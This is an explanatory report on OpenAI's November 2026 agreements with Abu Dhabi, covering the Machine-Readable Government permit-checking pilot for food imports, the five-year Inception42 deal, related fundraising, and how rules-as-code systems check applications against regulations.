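# OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Abu Dhabi on government services and education

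## What was signed in November 2026, and by whom?

On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi announced four agreements with OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Under one, OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against government rules. Another runs for five years and covers the use of OpenAI's technology in government, business and education across the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The other two, with an oil company and a state investor, have little to do with public services.

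Abu Dhabi is the largest of the UAE's seven emirates and contains the federal capital. It has its own government, with departments, regulators and digital services separate from the federal ministries. The two levels are easy to confuse because they share some leaders. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan is both ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. His son Sheikh Khaled is the emirate's crown prince and chairs its Executive Council, which works much like a cabinet. The distinction matters here because the permit project belongs to the emirate's government, while the five-year agreement is for the whole country.

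OpenAI supplies the models in every case. The main government body is the Department of Government Enablement (DGE), which runs the emirate's digital government. The third party is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, which works with OpenAI through a subsidiary, Inception42. Inception42 is a company that sells AI services and consulting, not a government office, although much of what it has agreed with OpenAI concerns government.

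### The four agreements

According to the official statement from WAM, the UAE's state news agency, Sheikh Khaled met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then watched OpenAI and "Abu Dhabi-based entities" sign four agreements. An English text of the statement appears in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

The item on permits is called Machine-Readable Government (MRG). The Abu Dhabi Government and OpenAI launched it together, and DGE leads it. MRG turns a defined set of policies and regulations into rules that an AI system can check applications against, and officials keep the final decision. The first pilot, for food imports, is already in production at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority (ADAFSA), and the computing runs inside the UAE. Officials present the project as a step towards an "AI-native government",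 their term for the goal of building AI into all government work by 2027. *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (Free Press Journal, 2026) points out that there is one pilot so far and that nobody has announced how many other services will follow.

Inception42 and OpenAI are the only parties to the five-year agreement. They agreed to work together to support the adoption of AI across government, enterprise and education in the UAE, and to deliver AI products to large organisations there. OpenAI contributes its most advanced models and its engineering expertise. Inception42 contributes a consulting business and experience in applying AI. Its consultants would presumably identify where a model is useful in an organisation and help to install it.

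The agreement's intended customers are ministries, companies and schools, but none of them signed it. An agreement between two suppliers cannot by itself oblige a ministry or a school to buy anything, so each would probably need its own arrangement before its staff or pupils could use OpenAI's models. The announcement does not list these customers or give a number of users or a date for the first delivery.

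ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, signed with G42 (through Inception42) and OpenAI to build OpenAI's GPT models into its operations. Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign investors, signed with Inception42 and OpenAI to use AI for analysing investments, finding opportunities and assessing risk. These two deals may show what the five-year agreement is supposed to produce elsewhere, since in both the client itself signed a contract with the two suppliers. The announcement mentions no school, university or education authority that has signed such a contract.

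### Why the count is confusing

There are four items in the statement, but its authors used the word "signed" for only three of them.

| Item | Parties | Verb in the statement | Stated term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-Readable Government | Abu Dhabi Government, OpenAI | launched | none |
| AI adoption in government, enterprise and education | Inception42, OpenAI | signed | five years |
| AI in ADNOC's operations | ADNOC, G42 (through Inception42), OpenAI | signed | none |
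| AI for investment analysis | Mubadala, Inception42, OpenAI | signed | none |

The wording is probably not a translation error, because the Arabic text in Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يلتقي سام ألتمان* (2026) makes the same distinction. It uses a verb for launching with MRG and verbs for signing or concluding with the other three. But in the Arabic, the Abu Dhabi Government launches MRG "in cooperation with" OpenAI, which makes the government the project's owner and OpenAI its helper, whereas in the English the two launch it jointly.

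The ADNOC, Mubadala and five-year items are contracts between named parties, while MRG is the launch of a project. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts MRG to reach four signatures, crediting the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Most likely, a signed document exists for MRG and the statement describes the project instead of the document. If so, it is unclear what kind of document it is (a purchase of services, say, or a looser memorandum) and who signed it for the government. DGE leads and governs the project but may not have signed the document. MRG is also the only one of the four items in which neither G42 nor Inception42 appears.

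The place of education in the agreements is also easy to misread. Abu Dhabi announced education as one of the three fields of the five-year agreement and did not announce a separate agreement for its schools. The official statement lists government, energy and investment as the sectors for the agreements as a group, and mentions education only further down. The National put education alongside government services in its headline, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), and Free Press Journal listed it as a fourth sector beside the official three. A reader who saw only those reports could easily think that Abu Dhabi had signed a separate schools agreement.

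Both MRG and the five-year agreement cover government, but the statement doesn't explain how the two relate. Inception42 could in principle sell permit-checking systems to other public bodies under the five-year agreement, or the two could stay separate, with DGE extending MRG by itself.

### What the parties have not published

Only the five-year agreement has a stated length, and its start date isn't given. If the term runs from the day of signing, it ends in November 2031. The announcement gives no price for any of the four items. Neither the two versions of the official statement nor Free Press Journal's report includes the text of a contract or any information about competitive bidding.

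This leaves several practical questions open, though it does not prove that there was no tender or that the parties will never publish the terms. It is unclear whether Inception42 has the sole right to sell OpenAI's products to large UAE organisations. If it does, a ministry or university that wants them has only one seller to bargain with. Inception42 may also have promised to buy a minimum amount from OpenAI over the five years, or only to work together. Cost matters most for MRG, because nobody outside can compare the system's price with the staff time it saves without knowing what DGE pays.

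### How the partnership came about

Contact between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's leaders goes back at least to April 2025, when Sheikh Khaled met Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, to discuss the company's latest products and their uses in various sectors, according to Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed receives Chief Financial Officer of OpenAI* (2025).

Altman met the UAE president at Qasr Al Shati in Abu Dhabi on 27 September 2025. They discussed closer cooperation between OpenAI and its counterparts in the country, according to The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025), published on the president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, ties that cooperation to the country's plans for an "integrated AI ecosystem" and a knowledge-based economy. Sheikh Khaled and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a deputy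 ruler of Abu Dhabi, also attended. According to the president's website, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had given Altman its first honorary doctorate.

The partnership started in early 2026, an official told The National. That fits with MRG already being in production at a food safety authority on the day of the signing, since such a system needs months of preparation. Some earlier understanding between DGE and OpenAI must have covered that work. The ceremony on 2 November therefore made public, and perhaps formalized, work that officials and engineers had been doing for much of the year. The five-year agreement looks more like a beginning, because the statement describes it entirely in the future tense.

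### OpenAI's fundraising in the Gulf

That autumn, OpenAI was also trying to raise a very large sum from investors, some of them in Abu Dhabi. One was MGX, an AI investment company that had already invested in OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported in June that MGX's AI fund had raised close to $50 billion from outside investors and was putting it into OpenAI, its competitor xAI, chips and data centres. The money OpenAI receives through MGX may therefore not all be Abu Dhabi's own.

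On 5 October, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, described talks over a $30 billion round with MGX, other UAE funds and the asset manager BlackRock. A day later the Chinese business outlet Jiemian, in *多家阿联酋基金和贝莱德据悉商谈参与OpenAI最新一轮300亿美元融资* (2026), reported that the UAE funds would form a consortium and that the talks were about a combined investment of up to $10 billion. Citing the Financial Times, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported that by 31 October, two days before the signing in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI had lowered its target to about $20 billion because some investors had cut their commitments during an AI sell-off.

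The first part of the round closed in the week of the signing. On 6 November a source told Reuters that OpenAI had secured $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Two investors said that MGX and the Japanese group SoftBank had taken part, and that OpenAI had at first wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) does not give MGX's share, so it is unclear how much of the $10 billion under discussion in October arrived.

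OpenAI's funding round was still open in early December. *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion on 1 December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), citing the same newspaper, added that the company had given investors more time to commit and that one financial adviser could not name a single wealthy client who was interested. Reports differ on how much OpenAI raised. A CNBC figure of $15 billion circulated on 12 November, and *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) repeated it from a post on X. The Financial Times, which had six sources on the fundraising, put the first close at about $11 billion in December. The lower figure seems safer, and it leaves OpenAI about $9 billion short of its reduced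 target.

An Abu Dhabi investor thus bought into OpenAI in the same week that Abu Dhabi entities signed contracts with it, but none of these reports contains evidence that either deal depended on the other. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) covers the agreements and the fundraising talks in a single summary but does not claim that they were linked. SoftBank, which has no part in the Abu Dhabi agreements, joined the same close. The contract texts might show whether there was a link, if the parties release them.

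## Which government services are covered, and what was automated already?

MRG covers one service so far, food imports at ADAFSA. The official statement of 2 November mentioned permits and certificates in general but didn't name a second service. A day later, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) reported that Abu Dhabi plans to add construction permits, business and freelance licences, access to government data, staff rules and procurement. Abu Dhabi also plans to connect MRG to TAMM, its single app and website for government services.

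| Status | Services or cases | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Food imports at ADAFSA | In production by 2 November 2026 |
| Planned | Construction permits, business licences, freelance licences | None announced |
| Planned | Data access, compliance with staff rules, procurement | None announced |
| Planned | Integration with TAMM | None announced |
| Excluded from autonomous decisions | High-stakes areas, and cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services | Does not apply |

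Residents and companies apply for the permits and licences on this list. The other planned uses are mostly internal. A data access check might determine whether one department may see another's records, and a procurement check might determine whether a purchase followed the tendering rules. Mistakes in these checks would affect officials and suppliers before the public, so these uses may be easier to start with.

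The planned services also differ in how much work is needed before the rules can be applied. A freelance licence probably depends on a few documents and conditions, but a building application includes drawings, and a person or system first has to extract heights and distances from them.

The exclusions apply to types of cases, so one service can include both excluded and non-excluded cases. For example, renewing a freelance licence when nothing has changed looks routine, but refusing a first licence may stop a person from working, which sounds like a matter of eligibility. DGE has not published a list that shows whether such cases are excluded.

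The wording also allows AI to check an excluded case, as long as a person decides it. But officials are supposed to make the final decision in every MRG case, so it is odd to exclude only some cases from autonomous decisions. DGE may expect to let the system decide some routine cases alone later. Or the exclusion may be a general safeguard, written without much thought about how it fits with the promise that officials make every final decision.

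### Is MRG active in 40 government entities?

Forty government departments and agencies almost certainly don't use MRG yet, although CairoScene's list of planned applications could easily give that impression. The list ends with the words "with use cases currently active across 40 government entities".

Before the partnership with OpenAI began, the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) had reported more than 100 AI use cases in over 40 government entities, ahead of the GITEX technology fair in October 2025.

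*TAMM & AI in Government* (Yovchev, 2026), an interview with Wesam Lootah, DGE's head of digital government, repeated the same numbers a month before MRG launched. Lootah's examples had little to do with permits. More than 10,000 physicians use AI to see a patient's information during an appointment, and software monitors more than 625 road cameras for accidents and hazards. The figure of 40 entities therefore covers all the government's AI projects, and ADAFSA is the only entity known to use MRG.

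These totals are also weak because they have hardly changed. DGE reported more than 100 live use cases in 2025 and again in February, October and December 2026. Its pipeline has stayed at roughly 200 more since February. Officials may be repeating a safe minimum while the real number grows, or few projects may have left the pipeline. DGE has not published a definition of "use case" either, so a citywide camera network and a small office tool could each count as one.

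### What the food import pilot covers

Importing food typically takes several approvals, which vary by product. A company needs a trade licence from the emirate and clearance from customs. It usually also needs a health certificate from the exporting country and, for meat, a halal certificate. ADAFSA is responsible for food safety within Abu Dhabi. The federal Ministry of Climate Change and Environment oversees imports, local production and sales, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Food Safety Oversight Covers Imports, Local Production and Sales* (2026). An importer may also have to register a product with the federal government before selling it.

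The pilot appears to cover only the paperwork in ADAFSA's part of this. According to CairoScene, the system converts written policy into automated compliance checks. The most concrete example so far comes from a talk at GITEX in December. *AI-native state* (Pereira, 2026) reports that Saud Al Dhawyani, DGE's executive director for cloud and infrastructure, used coffee beans and their origin to explain how MRG works.

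Coffee is a favourable example because it is dry, keeps well and raises no question of halal slaughter. If its origin is acceptable and the documents are in order, there may be little left to decide. Frozen chicken would involve more certificates and probably more inspections. According to EconoTimes, food safety authorities in the UAE also inspect premises and test samples when necessary, which a language model cannot do. MRG can shorten the document review, but consignments that need laboratory tests still have to wait for them.

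It is unclear whether the pilot covers federal rules. If it covers only ADAFSA's own requirements, a shipment could pass the AI check and then wait for customs or a ministry. Al Dhawyani's claim that import clearance has fallen from days to minutes could therefore refer to either ADAFSA's decision or the release of the goods.

DGE has not said when the pilot started or how many applications, importers or products it covers. "In production" normally means that a system handles real cases rather than test data, so it could be checking anything from ten applications a day from one company to every food import into the emirate. The partnership began in early 2026, so the pilot can have run for several months at most.

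CairoScene reports that the pilot runs in collaboration with Inception42, a detail the official statement left out. If this is right, G42 has a part in all four of the November items, and Inception42 is gaining experience that would help it sell similar systems to other public bodies.

There has been little news of the pilot since early November. Al Dhawyani made a new claim about speed in a December talk, but Pereira's account of the talk doesn't mention a second live service.

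Business licensing is one area where other reforms are already under way. TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi places speed of doing business top priority* (2026) reported in November that the Abu Dhabi Department of Economic Development wants to cut the time a business needs to start operating by about 53%. The department measures that time from when the business receives its licence, so a faster licence under MRG would not count towards the target, although faster permits for later steps might.

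### What TAMM had already automated

Most simple transactions between residents and the government were online well before MRG. TAMM (roughly "consider it done") began as an attempt to merge dozens of separate agency websites. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users can renew an identity card, book a doctor or pay a parking fine through TAMM. DGE runs both TAMM and MRG, so connecting them should not require an agreement between departments.

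In the October interview, Lootah told Yovchev that TAMM offers more than 1,170 services to more than 4.5 million people and processes over 17 million transactions a year, 96% of them "completed autonomously". Officials now use these figures most, though by December Al Dhawyani was citing about 1,200 services and 5 million people. The services include some private ones.

The 96% is easy to misread. It seems to be the latest in a series of rising figures, but DGE has measured something different each time:

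- In March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) reported that more than 73% of transactions in an earlier version, TAMM 3.0, were instantaneous.
- In its review of 2025, the Department of Government Enablement reported that TAMM resolved 95% of requests through AI.
- In October 2026 Lootah reported that TAMM completed 96% of transactions autonomously.

The first figure measures speed, and paying a fine by card can be instant without any AI. The second counts "requests", which could include questions to a chatbot. In the third, "autonomously" may only mean that no employee handled the transaction, which would also include every card payment. None of the three measures how often AI makes decisions about applications.

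The 96% figure leaves 4% of the 17 million transactions, or roughly 680,000 a year and 1,900 a day. These presumably include many of the cases in which an official has to read something and check it against a rule, which is the work MRG is for. A parking fine and a building application each count as one transaction, so the remaining 4% could easily take up most of the staff's time.

It is also unclear how new automated compliance checks are in Abu Dhabi. In 2025, the Abu Dhabi Media Office listed "predictive decision processing for routine approvals and compliance checks" among the features of TAMM 4.0, then the next version of TAMM. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) says it launched a new version at GITEX on 15 October 2025. Either those checks did less than the description suggests, or MRG partly replaces something that already existed.

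### AutoGov acts for the applicant

AutoGov is a feature of TAMM that completes routine tasks for people before they ask. Rashid (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* that the government launched it in October 2025 and that it renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments. Lootah told Yovchev that, to renew a licence, AutoGov detects that the renewal date is near, checks whether the holder is eligible and then coordinates with the departments involved.

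Using it is optional. In October, Ruba Al Hassan, another director general at DGE, told an audience how it handles car registration. A resident enters some preferences and consents once, and then no longer has to think about renewals. Automatic renewal works best when little has changed since the last time. It also depends on people being comfortable with the government acting on their behalf, and Rashid described trust and privacy as the difficult part.

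AutoGov prepares and submits applications for residents, while MRG helps the officials who receive them. Once TAMM and MRG are connected, AutoGov could in principle submit a licence renewal and MRG could check it, with a person involved only at the last step. DGE has not described this arrangement, but it would fit Al Dhawyani's hope that people won't need to know which form to file or which office to approach.

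### The 2025–2027 strategy and the other suppliers

All of this is part of the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, which has a budget of AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion). Its goals include automating every government process, deploying more than 200 AI systems and moving all of government onto a "sovereign cloud". This is rented computing that stays under local control even when a foreign company supplies the technology. CairoScene describes MRG as part of the strategy. DGE has not disclosed how much of the budget goes to OpenAI.

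Several large companies were working on the strategy before OpenAI, and Microsoft has the broadest role. In March 2025 DGE signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a sovereign cloud that can handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day. TAMM uses Microsoft software.

In July 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it had given 26,000 more civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, raising the number of licences from 9,000 to 35,000. The department also plans more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for work such as processing documents, answering residents' questions and analysing policy.

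Oracle and Nvidia announced a second platform in October 2025, with Core42 and the consultancy Deloitte. Cabral reported in *Oracle and Nvidia to boost Abu Dhabi government services* that it would provide roughly 160 AI tools, including automatic notices about benefit eligibility and licence renewals. Oracle and Nvidia expected it to process more than three quarters of service queries instantly. These functions are close to AutoGov's, but the announcements don't explain how the two are related.

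Inception's work overlaps most clearly with MRG. Inception is also a G42 company and, judging by its name, probably a forerunner of Inception42. In February 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) agreed with Inception to develop AI for procurement and human resources. The procurement tools register suppliers, handle repetitive orders, help with negotiations and draft requests for proposals. The human resources AI matches Emirati job seekers with vacancies and learns from who is hired and who stays. The department expected about 25 use cases in procurement and at least 10 in human resources.

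MRG's planned applications also include procurement and staff rules. MRG could complement Inception's tools, which help officials buy things and fill posts, by checking whether each purchase or appointment followed the rules. Staff could also end up with two overlapping systems. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) says that in October 2025 it also gave employees a platform for building AI tools without writing code.

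OpenAI's contribution to government services therefore looks fairly narrow. Abu Dhabi already had the cloud, the app, the office assistant and automatic licence renewal. MRG adds a common format for regulations and a link from each assessment to the clause behind it. CairoScene reports that officials can also use the format to look for rules from different departments that overlap or conflict, and to test a proposed rule before introducing it. None of the earlier supplier announcements describes anything like this. These uses may be more valuable than faster permits, because a contradiction between two departments' rules delays every applicant until someone finds it.

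With this many suppliers, Abu Dhabi does not depend on OpenAI for its digital services as a whole. At the GITEX session in December, Mikko Lavanti of the network company Nokia advised governments to avoid relying on a single provider and to "have options". But the local partner is nearly always G42, whose companies are involved in the Microsoft cloud agreement, the Oracle platform, the procurement tools and the OpenAI agreements. Replacing G42 would therefore probably be harder than replacing any one of the American firms.

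### How many civil servants have had AI training?

Officials will have to judge what MRG produces, and Abu Dhabi has published several figures for how many of them have learned to use AI. In 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office reported that over 95% of the government's more than 30,000 employees, or at least 28,500 people, had completed "comprehensive AI training".

Two newer figures for training government employees in AI appear to conflict. A Gulf News headline reported a plan to train 20,000 by the end of 2026. On 7 October 2026, CairoScene reported 23,000 by 2027, in a programme developed with OpenAI, Microsoft and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The simplest explanation is that both describe one programme, with 20,000 people trained by the end of 2026 and another 3,000 in 2027. But if "by 2027" means before 2027 starts, the deadlines are the same, and the outlets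 may have counted different groups of staff.

If 95% of the workforce had finished a course a year earlier, the new programme is probably a second, more advanced round for many of the same employees, and neither figure makes sense as a count of people new to AI. The Copilot rollout also had its own training and certificates, so one civil servant could appear in three totals.

The October programme shows that OpenAI was helping to train Abu Dhabi's civil servants before the November ceremony. The published numbers count participants but don't measure their skills. An ADAFSA officer who approves imports with MRG needs to notice when the system has applied the wrong rule to a shipment, but DGE has not reported whether any of the courses teach or test that.

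## How does the system check an application against the rules?

As announced, MRG works in four steps:

1. A team translates a defined set of policies and regulations into machine-readable rules.
2. The system compares the facts in an application with those rules.
3. It returns an assessment that cites the clause behind it.
4. An official reads the assessment and decides.

The translation happens once for each regulation, and again whenever the regulation changes. The rest happens for every application.

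DGE has not said who does the translating, and it matters a good deal. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), a paper about a programming language for law, describes contractors' attempts to modernise the French military's payroll. Pay depended on 174 bonuses and supplements, and the programmers had almost no contact with the people who understood the rules. Three attempts failed, and some military spouses received paychecks of three cents.

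Before the system can compare an application with the rules, it has to find the product, the dates and the issuing authority in the importer's forms and attachments. Some of the attachments are probably scans in foreign languages. The announcements don't describe this stage, though it may be where a language model helps most.

The cited clause shows the official where to look, but it doesn't prove that the system applied the clause correctly or that no other clause mattered. The sources differ on what the system returns. CairoScene describes "decisions" linked to clauses, while the official statement carried by Gulf News describes "assessments" that assist officials. The statement's wording fits better with the promise that a person decides. It is unclear whether officials see a recommendation to approve or refuse, or just a list of passed and failed checks, because DGE has not published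 an example of either.

### A worked example: the 34-day-old certificate

This example is invented, and its article numbers and conditions do not come from ADAFSA's regulations. Suppose a rule reads:

> **Article 12(3).** Chilled meat must have a veterinary certificate issued no more than 30 days before shipment.

An importer applies to bring in chilled lamb. The certificate has the date 1 September 2026, and the lamb left on 5 October, 34 days later. In simple code, the condition might look like this:

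```
age = shipment_date - certificate_date     # in days

if age > 30:
    result = "fail"
    clause = "Article 12(3)"
else:
    result = "pass"
```

The official would then see something like this:

| Check | Found | Required | Result | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of veterinary certificate at shipment | 34 days | 30 days or less | Fail | Article 12(3) |

Anyone can confirm the result by looking at two dates and one sentence. The lamb has already left, so a newer certificate wouldn't help. The official would have to refuse the application or use whatever discretion the law allows.

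Even this short program contains a mistake. If a vet issued the certificate two days *after* shipment, its age would be −2, which is less than 30, so the certificate would pass. A person reading Article 12(3) would see that the certificate has to predate the shipment, but the programmer has to add that condition. The written rule can also leave the meaning of "shipment" open, while the programmer has to choose one, such as the loading date or the sailing date.

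Exceptions cause more trouble. Suppose Article 19, several pages later, allows 45 days for goods that travel by sea. If the lamb came by ship, its certificate was valid, and a system that checked only Article 12(3) would have reached the wrong result even though it cited that article accurately.

Merigoux and colleagues use an American tax rule on home sales, in which later paragraphs modify earlier ones, as their main example. The first paragraph exempts the profit from tax if the seller has owned and lived in the home for two of the past five years. The second caps the exemption at $250,000, and the third raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. A later paragraph cancels the whole exemption for anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. A surviving spouse can sometimes keep the higher cap, but the program has to check whether the couple met the conditions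 just before the death.

The paper's answer is to build the language on "default logic". In default logic a general rule holds when its conditions are true, unless an exception applies, and a ranking settles which rule wins when several could. The importer's case would then start with a default limit of 30 days and an exception of 45 days for sea freight:

```
limit = 30
if transport == "sea":
    limit = 45                             # Article 19

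if age < 0 or age > limit:
    result = "fail"
```

### Where judgement begins

Another invented condition might read, "Article 14. Products must be adequately labelled in Arabic." Once a person or a model has read the label, code can check whether it has Arabic text and an expiry date. Checking whether the labelling is adequate is harder, because the list of allergens may be in tiny print, or the importer's own sticker may cover half of it.

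The regulator could define the word, for example by setting a minimum letter height. Checking labels would then be routine, although a label could meet every condition and still mislead a shopper. Alternatively, a model could assess a photograph of the label, or the system could pass the question to an official. CairoScene reports that people still handle the complex cases, which suggests the last option. It is less clear how the system identifies a complex case, since one vague word can appear in an otherwise ordinary application.

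The citations for the certificate, Article 12(3), and the label, Article 14, would look the same on an official's screen. The official can decide the certificate question from the clause and two dates, but the label clause is vague, so the official still has to judge whether the label complies. Traceability is therefore much more useful for fixed conditions than for vague ones, and it would help if the screen marked each condition as one or the other.

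Merigoux and colleagues limit rules as code to laws with well-defined terms, where nobody normally expects human judgement. They give tax, family benefits and pensions as examples, and call such laws "algorithms in disguise". Food import rules are probably a mixture, with many dates and document lists but also words like "adequately", "suitable" and "fit for consumption".

### Three ways to build such a system

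"Machine-readable" could describe quite different software. The main designs differ in what the AI model does once an application arrives.

| Design | When an application arrives | When a rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh reading | A model reads the regulation and the application, and reasons in ordinary language | Staff replace the text |
| Fixed code | A program that a model helped to write checks the facts | Staff revise and recheck the program |
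| Mixed | A model extracts facts or interprets vague terms, and code applies the fixed conditions | Staff revise the code and sometimes the model's instructions |

Fresh reading is the easiest to set up. The model can handle unusual documents and vague wording, but it may treat two identical applications differently, and its written explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

With fixed code, the language model finishes its work before the first application arrives. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a trial on Article 6 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That article lists the grounds on which an organisation may lawfully handle personal data. A language model produced both if-then rules and a matching program from a single prompt, and legal experts then checked and refined them. The finished program gives readable explanations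 of its results. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) uses a similar method with the programming language Python, and its code keeps the nesting of the original provisions and the references between paragraphs. Fixed code gives the same answer to the same facts every time, so it also repeats any mistake in every case until someone notices.

*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) is an example of the mixed design. In a loop, one component turns a regulation into a code template and another checks it. The system then fills in the template with the facts of each case. The template records separately whether a rule applies, whether the applicant complied, and what the legal consequence is. For the lamb, the questions would be whether the product is chilled meat, whether 34 days is within the limit, and whether a failure means refusal. Separating them is useful because an official may agree that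 the certificate is too old but disagree about the consequence.

The best design could well depend on how likely a model is to get the translation or the facts wrong, which is a separate question.

### Which design does Abu Dhabi use?

The announcements don't identify the design. CairoScene's phrase "automated compliance checks" seems to describe code, but according to the official statement, "real-time model computation" runs on GPUs, the specialised chips that AI models need. Simple checks, such as subtracting one date from another, don't need a GPU. If the statement is accurate, a model runs while the system handles applications, so the system is unlikely to use fixed code alone.

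The model may still read the regulations afresh for each application. Stanciuc and Free Press Journal both describe regulations in a form or format that AI systems can read. Converting them would be odd if the model worked this way, since a current language model can read an ordinary PDF. But the conversion might involve little more than tidying the text and numbering its clauses so that the model can cite them.

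A mixed design seems most likely. It would explain both the conversion and the GPUs, and it suits food imports, where somebody has to extract dates from foreign certificates before any rule can apply. Publishing one machine-readable regulation and a sample assessment would show which design the system uses, without revealing anything about a particular importer.

OpenAI and Abu Dhabi have not named the model that MRG uses either. The official statement mentions "GPT models" only for ADNOC, the oil company. MRG may use GPT-5.2, which was the only model that OpenAI's service for running models inside the UAE supported when Middle East AI News published *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. But that report seems to concern company ChatGPT accounts, and MRG's engineers would probably connect to a model directly through software, where the choice of models may be different.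 OpenAI may also have added models since.

A newer version of the model may read the same certificate differently or change how it interprets "adequately", so DGE would need to retest the system at every upgrade. Retesting would matter most if the system uses fresh reading. In a mixed design, an upgrade could change the extracted facts but not the 30-day limit.

### Finding conflicts and testing changes

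The common format's two further uses, comparing departments' rules and testing a change in advance, are separate from deciding applications.

In another invented example, the food authority requires the original veterinary certificate to travel with the goods, while the port requires the same original at its office before the ship arrives. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but no importer can obey both. If both rules are in code, a program can search for a set of facts that satisfies them together and report a conflict if no such set exists. Overlaps are a milder problem. If one department accepts certificates up to 30 days old and another accepts them up to 60 days old, every shipment that passes the stricter check also passes the looser one, so the 60-day check only adds a form for importers who need both approvals.

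Comparing departments' rules only works if the departments mean the same thing by the same words. If one counts from loading and the other from sailing, the program may miss a real conflict or report a false one. Even with a common file format, lawyers and officials still have to agree on shared definitions, which is slow work. The comparison also requires translated rules from at least two departments. The announcements name only one MRG pilot, at ADAFSA, so most of this benefit is probably still to come, unless DGE has already translated other departments' rules.

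Testing a change is simpler. Officials could lower the 30-day limit to 21 in a copy of the rules and run last year's applications through it. If 120 out of 1,000 applications had certificates between 22 and 30 days old, those 120 would newly fail. That estimate would be better than a guess, though the real number would probably be lower because importers would learn about the change and get their certificates later.

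If the system runs fixed code, any difference in results before and after a change comes from the change. If a model rereads the regulation each time, some of the 120 failures might come from the model answering inconsistently, and officials would have to repeat the test several times to find out how many.

### Is it the world's first?

The official statement calls MRG "the world's first AI-native Machine-Readable Government initiative". Without the word "AI-native", the claim would be wrong by decades.

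In the 1980s Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) treats this as an early demonstration that a computer can apply legislation. The paper also describes LegalRuleML, a later standard for writing legal rules in a structured format. LegalRuleML can record when a rule is in force and link each rule to the passage of law it came from, so the idea behind MRG's traceability isn't new either.

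Governments took up rules as code well before MRG as well. OpenFisca, a free software project that began in France in 2011, turns tax and benefit law into code. Its users can alter a rule and calculate who would gain or lose, much like the policy testing that Abu Dhabi describes. Other government efforts include:

- New Zealand's Better Rules project, from 2018
- work in Denmark, also from 2018
- a gaming regulation that New South Wales, in Australia, put into code in 2020
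- the French tax administration's use of Catala

By 2020 there was enough of this work for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to publish a report about it, *Cracking the Code*. The report encouraged governments to produce an official machine-readable version of a rule alongside the ordinary text. New Zealand's project had similarly brought policy staff, lawyers and programmers together while they were still working out the rules. Drafting the text and code together is more ambitious in one respect than MRG, which, as announced, translates regulations that already exist. If the team notices that "shipment" has two meanings, it can fix the wording before it becomes law.

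Catala is an example of how carefully rules can be translated into code without a language model. Its code follows the statute paragraph by paragraph, so a lawyer can compare the two. Its developers proved mathematically that the core steps of converting Catala code into ordinary software are correct. While coding the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official implementation.

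In a looser sense, any tax office that calculates bills by computer has been applying coded law for years. Merigoux and colleagues describe a French income tax system designed in 1990. Its 80,000 lines were written in a language that only a handful of experts could read, so the public could hardly inspect the rules. If Abu Dhabi published its machine-readable rules, MRG would improve on that system, whether or not it was the first of its kind.

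Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) was already using the term "AI-native" before the partnership with OpenAI began, when it called TAMM 4.0 the "most advanced AI-native government platform deployed globally". The department seems to apply the term to any service with AI at its centre. Read generously, the claim about MRG could mean that no other government had built a general-purpose language model into a live system of this kind from the start. That may be true, but proving it would require a survey of other governments, and the statement doesn't cite one.

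Older projects needed specialists to write each rule by hand, and early attempts to automate the work struggled. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* cites one on tax law in which complicated meanings could "overwhelm" the software. A language model can quickly draft the code for a new regulation. It can also read an applicant's scanned certificate, whereas older systems generally needed someone to type in the facts. This could make it affordable to cover services too small to justify a team of programmers. A lawyer still has to compare every drafted rule with the original text, which for a short regulation might take nearly as long as writing the code by hand.

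## How accurately can AI turn regulations into rules and apply them?

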